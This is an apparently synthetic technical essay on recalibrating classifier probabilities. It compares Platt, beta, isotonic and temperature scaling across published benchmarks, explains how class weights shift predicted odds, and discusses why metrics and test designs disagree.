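Calibration tends to produce this pattern because a necessary correction can improve the Brier score much more than an unnecessary one usually worsens it. For the earlier group of cases with a true probability of 0.3, suppose a calibrator replaces the model's prediction with the share of positives among 100 calibration cases. This share typically misses 0.3 by about 0.05, so replacing a prediction that was already 0.3 raises the Brier score by 0.3 × 0.7/100 = 0.0021 on average. Replacing a prediction of 0.5 lowers the score by an average of 0.2² - 0.0021 = 0.038, which is 18 times as much.

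Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a basic neural network were among the 21 classifiers, and they had a lot to gain from recalibration because their log-loss tended to be worse than that of a model that predicts the overall class shares for every case. The average over all 21 is therefore a poor guide to how recalibration will affect a good model.

Before calibration, CatBoost had the second-best average rank by both log-loss and Brier score, and recalibration generally made its log-loss worse. TabICL, a foundation model that ranked first, and the Explainable Boosting Machine also ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. However, TabPFN, another strong foundation model, did better with beta calibration.

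The calibrators may not have caused all of the damage to CatBoost. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that the calibrated models had fewer training cases, because some of the data went to the calibrator.

Recalibration helped XGBoost and LightGBM more than CatBoost, which was better calibrated to begin with. Manokhin reported average Brier score reductions of 5% for XGBoost and 1.5% for LightGBM. The benefit from recalibration is thus larger when the original calibration error is larger, at least with default settings.

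The calibrators looked more useful when measured by log-loss across the 21 classifiers. Beta calibration improved log-loss in 67.1% of cases and Venn-Abers in 63.2%, and both reduced it by about 14% on average. Platt scaling reduced it by 9.75% on average but improved only 49.8% of cases, so it was about as likely to hurt any one model as to help it. Venn-Abers had fewer very bad results than beta calibration but more than doubled average prediction time. Manokhin and Grønhaug ask whether the extra computing would be better used on a stronger model or more data.

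### Class weights shift the probabilities

Recalibration has a better record when training has made the probabilities wrong. A common cause is class weighting. When few cases are positive, people often multiply the loss on each positive case by a weight w, so that the rare class has more influence on training. The usual "balanced" choice for w is the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones.

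For a group of cases with a true probability of p, the weighted log-loss is lowest at a prediction q for which

q/(1-q) = w × p/(1-p)

The weight therefore multiplies the predicted odds by w and adds ln(w) to the log-odds. With w = 2.77, a well-fitted model would give these predictions:

| True probability | Prediction with w = 2.77 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 |

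Every prediction is too high, so the whole reliability curve lies below the diagonal rather than forming an S or an inverted S. The model is underconfident about probable negatives and overconfident about probable positives.

Subtracting ln(w), here 1.02, from the log-odds reverses the shift. Both Platt scaling on log-odds, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of -1.02, and beta calibration, with a = b = 1 and c = -1.02, can do this. Temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged even though the true probability in that case is 0.27.

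### Customer churn

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) examines models that predict which customers will leave a telecoms company. The dataset has 7,043 customers, of whom 1,869 left, so the balanced weight is 2.77, as in the table above. Roy trained the models with class weighting and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after recalibration, averaging over 15 random splits.

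| Model | Uncalibrated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.116 |
| Balanced random forest | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.113 |
| Gradient boosting (scikit-learn) | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Isotonic regression removed about 70% of CatBoost's calibration error, but recalibration usually made CatBoost's log-loss worse in Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiment. So how someone trains a model can matter more than which library they use.

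Roy reports ECE in detail but gives no table of Brier scores. An average gap of 0.113 still sets a minimum for the possible gain, because the calibration part of the Brier score was at least 0.113² = 0.013. That is several times the mean improvement in *CalArena*.

The gradient boosting model needed no correction. With about 1,400 test cases in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 from sampling noise. Roy lists this model as class-weighted, but scikit-learn's gradient boosting classifier has no class-weight setting, so it may have been trained without weights. Platt scaling made its calibration worse.

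Temperature scaling failed on CatBoost and the balanced forest. Roy attributes this to class weighting pushing the predictions into two clusters, near 0 and 1. The shift in log-odds is a simpler explanation, because no temperature can undo it, however the predictions are distributed.

The shift can be expensive. In Roy's cost model, losing a customer costs 24 months of charges and a retention offer costs $50. For a customer who pays $65 a month, an offer is worthwhile if the chance of leaving exceeds 50/1,560, or 3.2%. If a class-weighted model predicts 3.2%, the true chance is only about 1.2%, so the $50 offer prevents an expected loss of about $18.

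### Discarded donor kidneys

*Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning* (Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues, 2026) also found that recalibration helped XGBoost. The study used data on 4,080 deceased donors in Germany to predict whether at least one of a donor's kidneys would go to a patient, which happened for 77% of donors. Platt scaling lowered XGBoost's Brier score on 817 test donors from 0.129 to 0.124, which reduces RMSE by about 2%.

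Class weights probably explain much of the original error. Schliephacke and colleagues state in a reporting checklist that they applied no method for class imbalance, but the settings they list include class weights for XGBoost and the random forest. Discarded kidneys are the rare class, so the weights should make the models underestimate the probability of a transplant, as both did.

| Model | Class weights | Brier score before | Brier score after Platt scaling |
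|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | yes | 0.129 | 0.124 |
| Random forest | yes | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Single decision tree | no | 0.174 | 0.163 |
| Logistic regression | no | changed by at most 0.001 | |
| Neural network | no | changed by at most 0.001 | |

The single decision tree had no class weights, but Platt scaling still improved it by correcting a different error, severe overconfidence (a calibration slope of 0.13). Logistic regression was already well calibrated and the neural network was only mildly miscalibrated, and neither improved noticeably.

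Platt scaling corrected XGBoost's underestimate but not its overconfidence. The calibration slope stayed at 0.79. Schliephacke and colleagues fitted the calibrator on only 490 donors, and they warn that a calibrator fitted on so few cases transfers only partly to new ones. They recommend calibrating selectively, depending on model type.

The study did not include an unweighted XGBoost, so some of the improvement may only have undone avoidable damage from class weighting. If the weights are meant to catch more cases of the rare class, lowering the decision threshold should have the same effect. On the churn data, a threshold of 0.27 with no weights is equivalent in theory to a threshold of 0.5 with balanced weights, and it leaves the probabilities intact.

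## Why the tests disagree: baselines, metrics and the data used to calibrate

The 13% drop in RMSE reported in the 2005 study and the win rate of about 0.5 reported in the 2026 study can both be right. The studies recalibrated different outputs, reported different measures and fitted their calibrators on different data, and each of these differences can turn a clear gain into a negligible one.

### One scale for all the results

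RMSE is the square root of the Brier score, so the 13% drop in RMSE is a 24% drop in the Brier score. For small changes, the percentage change in RMSE is about half the percentage change in the Brier score.

| Study | Recalibrated model | Fall in Brier score | Fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana | AdaBoost with trees, normalised vote f | 24% | 13% |
| Manokhin | XGBoost, default settings | 5% | 2.5% |
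| Manokhin | LightGBM, default settings | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Schliephacke and colleagues | XGBoost with class weights | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Berta and colleagues | seven kinds of tuned model, quadratic scaling | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The published figure for the last row is an absolute fall of 0.0034 in Brier score, so the row assumes an average score of 0.10 before recalibration. The same fall would lower RMSE by 3.5% from a starting score of 0.05, and by 0.9% from 0.20.

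The conversion is exact for one set of predictions but only approximate for averages over datasets. For example, if recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.01 on one dataset and leaves it at 0.16 on another, the mean RMSE falls by 17%, from 0.30 to 0.25. Converting that 17% gives a 31% fall in the Brier score, but the mean Brier score falls by only 15%, from 0.100 to 0.085. Even so, the gap between 13% and about 2% is far too large to come from rounding or averaging.

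### The starting point

Most of that gap probably comes from the formula used to turn the ensemble's scores into uncorrected predictions. Suppose half of all cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and a boosted ensemble with a total alpha of 5 gives both groups exactly the right score F. Its normalised votes are then 0.61 and 0.39, with an RMSE of 0.417. A perfect calibrator lowers this by 28%, to 0.300. Logistic correction of the same scores has an RMSE of 0.300 before any calibration, so the same calibrator can't improve it.

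The 2005 comparison started from the raw score f, while XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost already apply the sigmoid. Tuning can remove more of the error before any calibrator is applied. Berta and colleagues report that training of the TabRepo models stopped when log-loss on validation cases was lowest, except for logistic regression and random forests, which don't need early stopping. Bühlmann and Hothorn recommended the same stopping rule for getting good probabilities from boosting.

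For two-class problems, Berta and colleagues kept the settings with the highest AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher prediction than a random negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so settings chosen this way can still give probabilities that are all too extreme. Someone who chose settings by log-loss would probably start with better probabilities and gain less from a calibrator than the *CalArena* averages suggest.

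### Why a lower Brier score means better calibration

Recalibration can't reduce refinement error, because a calibrator can't divide a group of cases that share one output. It can increase the error by merging groups, but if it merges none, the error stays the same. Merging two equally large groups with observed frequencies o₁ and o₂ raises the refinement error by (o₁ - o₂)²/4. For the earlier groups with frequencies of 90% and 10%, the increase is 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25.

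Berta and colleagues therefore judge a calibrator by its "post-hoc improvement", the loss before recalibration minus the loss after it. This equals the fall in calibration error minus any rise in refinement error. If the Brier score falls by 0.003, calibration error must have fallen by at least 0.003. Computing the improvement requires no bins, so it avoids the main difficulty in measuring calibration error directly. This relationship holds for expected scores, so a small improvement on a small test set can be due to chance.

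The argument also holds only if the model stays the same and the calibrator uses only the model's output. Several studies break one of these conditions. Leathart and colleagues' calibration trees also use the original features, Kull and colleagues averaged three calibrated models, and Manokhin and Grønhaug trained their calibrated models on fewer cases. In all three studies, refinement error can rise or fall, so a change in the Brier score can't be attributed to calibration alone.

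### When the metrics disagree

The same calibrator can score well on one measure and terribly on another. The table shows the mean changes Berta and colleagues reported on TabRepo, and negative numbers again mean improvement. For more than two classes, ECE covers only the probability of the predicted class.

| Classes | Calibrator | Brier score | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Quadratic scaling | -0.0036 | -0.0127 | -0.0092 |
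| Two | Isotonic regression | -0.0023 | +0.1622 | -0.0181 |
| Two | Ten bins with equal counts | +0.0044 | +0.1252 | -0.0244 |
| More than two | Isotonic regression | -0.0045 | +0.1385 | -0.0134 |

On the two-class datasets, binning ranked first of 20 options by ECE but last by Brier score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Quadratic scaling ranked first by Brier score and thirteenth by ECE. Researchers who reported only ECE would therefore recommend the method that damaged the predictions most. ECE doesn't measure the refinement error that binning adds, and it tends to be lower for predictions that take only a few values. Ten distinct predictions fill at most ten of the fifteen bins used to compute ECE, so each occupied bin tends to hold more cases and its observed frequency is less noisy.

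A handful of cases can cause isotonic regression's poor log-loss. Software has to replace its predictions of exactly 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values to keep the loss finite. If the replacement for 0 is 10⁻¹⁵, one positive case with that prediction has a log-loss of 34.5, and four such cases in a test set of 1,000 add 0.138 to the mean. If the original model gave those four cases a probability of 0.02, changing it to 0 raises the Brier score by only 0.00016. The size of the log-loss penalty therefore depends heavily on the replacement value the programmer chose.

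Manokhin and Grønhaug's results show the same conflict, with isotonic regression lowering the Brier score on average but slightly raising log-loss. The Brier score is enough to judge whether recalibration lowers RMSE. A bookmaker or insurer who could lose a lot of money on an event the model called impossible should care more about log-loss.

A model that gives every case the same probability can still come first on a calibration measure. Manokhin and Grønhaug included a baseline that always predicts the overall share of positives in the training data, and ranked all 21 classifiers on the global estimated calibration index, a relative of ECE. The index divides each bin's distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram by the largest distance possible for that bin's mean prediction, averages the results over the cases, and subtracts the average from 1, so a perfect score is 1. The constant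 baseline had the best average rank, 3.16.

Manokhin and Grønhaug's test design made the baseline's first place almost inevitable. They drew the test sets so that each had nearly the same share of positives as the training data, and a constant prediction puts every case in one bin. If 20% of cases are positive, the baseline predicts 0.2, the observed rate is about 0.2, and the index is nearly perfect. Its Brier score is 0.16, the worst possible refinement error for that dataset. The baseline's first place is therefore not evidence against the other models, and Manokhin and Grønhaug use it to illustrate the flaw in measures of this type.

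### Holding out a calibration set

Manokhin and Grønhaug compared a model trained on all the training cases with a calibrated model trained on only part of them, so the change they report is the sum of two effects:

reported change = effect of fewer training cases + effect of the calibrator

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.100 when trained on all the cases and 0.102 when trained on three quarters of them, and a calibrator then lowers the second score to 0.101. If the calibrated model is compared with the one trained on all the cases, calibration appears to have made the predictions 1% worse, although it improved the model it was applied to by 1%.

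The smaller training sets seem to have affected the results. Every calibrator in the experiment lowered AUC more often than it raised it, even Platt scaling and beta calibration, which normally preserve the order of a model's predictions and so should not change AUC. Random differences between training runs could move AUC in either direction, but a tendency to fall suggests that the models had lost useful training cases. CatBoost also often took less computing time to train with a calibrator than without one, because training on fewer cases saved more time than calibration added.

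None of the published averages separates the two effects. The combined effect still matters to someone with a fixed amount of data, because they too would have to give up training cases, but it is a poor measure of whether the calibrators themselves work.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's comparison of ten methods has the opposite bias, because the uncalibrated models weren't trained on the 1,000 calibration cases either. This isolates the calibrator's effect better, but it overstates the benefit of recalibration for anyone who could have trained the uncalibrated model on all 5,000 cases.

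### Cross-validation and reused validation data

Cross-validated calibration avoids giving up training cases, but it fits the calibrator to the outputs of models trained on less data (80% of the training cases in Leathart and colleagues' experiments). If those models' log-odds are 1.5 times too large, the final model's might be only 1.3 times too large, because it has more data and overfits less. Dividing by 1.5 then leaves the final log-odds at 87% of the right size, which makes the calibrated model slightly underconfident. This mismatch applied to all three of Leathart and colleagues' calibrators, so it should affect their ranking less than it would affect a comparison between calibrated and uncalibrated models.

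The TabRepo predictions come from a cheaper arrangement. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the procedure for each dataset was:

1. Set aside a tenth of the data for testing.
2. Train eight models on the rest, each leaving out a different eighth, and record each model's predictions for the cases it left out.
3. Use those predictions to decide when to stop training and which of about 200 settings to keep.
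4. Fit the calibrator to the same predictions.

The validation cases have already been used to choose the stopping point and settings, although the model never trained on them directly. Those choices suit these particular cases, so the predictions probably look better on them than on new ones. If the log-odds are too large by a factor of 1.2 on the validation cases but 1.4 on new cases, the calibrator divides them by 1.2 and leaves those for new cases too large by a factor of about 1.17.

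Berta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but report that recalibration still produced substantial improvements on the test cases. The test cases played no part in steps 2 to 4, so the reported changes are a fair estimate of what this procedure achieves. A calibrator fitted to fresh cases might have done better, though, so the weak average gains on TabRepo may slightly understate what calibrators can do.

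| Source of the calibration cases | Used by | Likely bias in the comparison with no calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cases taken from the training set | Manokhin and Grønhaug | against the calibrator, because its model has less training data |
| Cases that neither model trains on | Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana | in favour of recalibration, if the uncalibrated model could have used them |
| Cross-validated predictions | Leathart and colleagues | none measured, because there is no uncalibrated baseline |
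| Reused validation predictions | Berta and colleagues | against the calibrator, because the predictions look too good |

### Splits, datasets and significance

Significance tests can also give different results because they differ in what they count as an observation. Leathart and colleagues first analysed each dataset separately, running ten-fold cross-validation ten times to get 100 differences in RMSE between two calibrators. An ordinary t-test would treat these as 100 independent results, but two training sets from the same run share eight ninths of their cases.

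They instead used Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test, which replaces the usual factor of 1/100 in the variance of the mean difference with 1/100 + 1/9, where 1/9 is the ratio of test cases to training cases. This makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large. A significant result means the difference would probably persist with other samples from the same source, but it doesn't show that the difference would appear on another dataset.

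To generalise across datasets, Leathart and colleagues counted the significant wins and losses and applied a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a count that lopsided. The test treats each dataset as one toss but discards draws, and most of their comparisons were draws, meaning they showed no significant difference. Counting every difference visible in their RMSE table for boosted trees, significant or not, gives a much less lopsided result.

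| Calibration tree compared with | Significant wins and losses | Exact p-value | All wins and losses | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 9 and 0 | 0.004 | 16 and 13 | 0.71 |
| Isotonic regression | 7 and 0 | 0.016 | 18 and 10 | 0.18 |

The two counts are consistent because the calibration tree's losses were mostly tiny, while some of its wins were large. The significant wins show that clear differences favour the calibration tree, but not that it is likely to help on the next dataset. Leathart and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 for seven wins and no losses, which matches a normal approximation. That approximation understates the p-value with so few datasets, and the exact value is above their 1% threshold.

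Berta and colleagues treat whole datasets as the unit for a different reason. The eight models on each dataset are tested on the same cases, so an unusual test set affects all eight. To get an interval for a win rate, they draw 104 datasets at random with replacement, keep all eight models for each, and recompute the average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on which datasets happened to be in the benchmark.

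The margin of error depends heavily on what counts as an independent observation. For quadratic scaling, the mean change in Brier score was -0.0036, with a margin of 0.0039 when each of the 104 datasets counts as one observation. Counting all 832 dataset-model pairs as independent would shrink the margin to about 0.0014, making the same result look clearly significant without any new data.

Manokhin and Grønhaug report no significance tests and ran five-fold cross-validation only once. Beta calibration improved the Brier score in 57.5% of their results. With 21 classifiers, 30 datasets and five folds, there are up to 3,150 results. If they were all independent, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. If the results on each dataset always agreed, it would be 9 points, and a true rate of 50% could easily produce 57.5% by chance. The true standard error is somewhere between the two.

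### Mean change, share improved and win rate

Even with perfect data, the usual summaries can rank calibrators in opposite orders. For example, calibrator A could lower the Brier score by 0.020 on three of ten datasets and raise it by 0.002 on the other seven. Calibrator B could raise it by 0.001 on one of those seven and lower it by 0.001 on the other nine datasets. A would then have the lower (better) mean score, but B would have the lower score on seven of the ten datasets.

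| Option | Mean change in Brier score | Share of datasets improved | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional large gains | -0.0046 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Frequent small gains | -0.0008 | 90% | 0.8 |
| No calibration | 0 | not applicable | 0.4 |

The calibrator with the best mean has a lower win rate than doing nothing. A company that runs hundreds of models and wants the lowest total error should still prefer that calibrator. Someone with a single model and no way to check the result might prefer one that usually helps a little. Win rate is useful for choosing among calibrators, but it depends on which methods are in the benchmark, so adding a few bad ones raises the win rate of all the others.

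Real results show the same reversals. On TabRepo's datasets with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues found that CatBoost, used as a calibrator, had the largest mean improvement in Brier score but ranked no higher than third by win rate. In their earlier experiments on the two-class datasets, isotonic regression raised mean log-loss by 0.09, yet a rank-based test showed no significant difference between it and no calibration. The test averages the 21 results for each dataset and then ranks the methods within that dataset, so it ignores how far apart their averages are.

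A rank test can also detect an effect that is unclear from the mean. On log-loss, the rank test favoured quadratic scaling over no calibration, but the interval for its mean change in *CalArena* easily includes zero. Quadratic scaling evidently helps fairly often, but a few very large changes make the mean uncertain.

Averaging percentage changes can give a different result from averaging absolute changes. If the Brier score rises from 0.010 to 0.012 on one dataset and falls from 0.20 to 0.18 on another, the mean percentage change is +5%, but the mean absolute change is -0.009. Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged percentages, which gives more weight to datasets where the original error was small. The *CalArena* averages are absolute, which gives more weight to datasets where the original error was large.

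### A test for boosted trees

A cleaner test would start with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, each tuned by log-loss and without class weights. For every dataset, it would set aside test cases and divide the rest into a larger part A and a smaller part B. All tuning and early stopping would use only the cases available for training. The test would then score four versions of each model:

1. trained on A, with no calibrator
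2. the same model, with a calibrator fitted on B
3. trained on A and B, with no calibrator
4. the model from step 3, with a calibrator fitted to cross-validated predictions

Comparing versions 1 and 2 measures the effect of the calibrator alone. The refinement argument applies to this comparison because the model doesn't change. Comparing versions 1 and 3 measures the value of the extra training cases. Comparing version 3 with versions 2 and 4 shows whether someone with a fixed amount of data should recalibrate, and how.

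The researchers should choose one or two calibrators in advance, such as beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds, because the best of 19 calibrators will look good partly by luck. They should also measure each model's calibration slope before recalibration. If calibrators work by correcting overconfidence or underconfidence, they should help most where the slope is far from 1.

A control would show how much harm a needless calibrator does. The researchers could replace the outcomes in B and the test set with random ones drawn from version 1's probabilities. Version 1 would then be perfectly calibrated, so any rise in the Brier score after recalibration would come from fitting noise.

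For each library, the analysis should average over several splits within each dataset and then treat datasets as the unit. It should report the mean change in Brier score and RMSE, the share of datasets that improved, and an interval from resampling whole datasets. Finding enough datasets may be the hardest requirement to meet. The changes on TabRepo had a standard deviation of about 0.02. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a mean improvement of 0.0034 requires about 270 datasets, and TabRepo has only 104. The changes may vary less for boosted trees alone than for the full mix of models, and the predictions released with *CalArena* are enough to check this.
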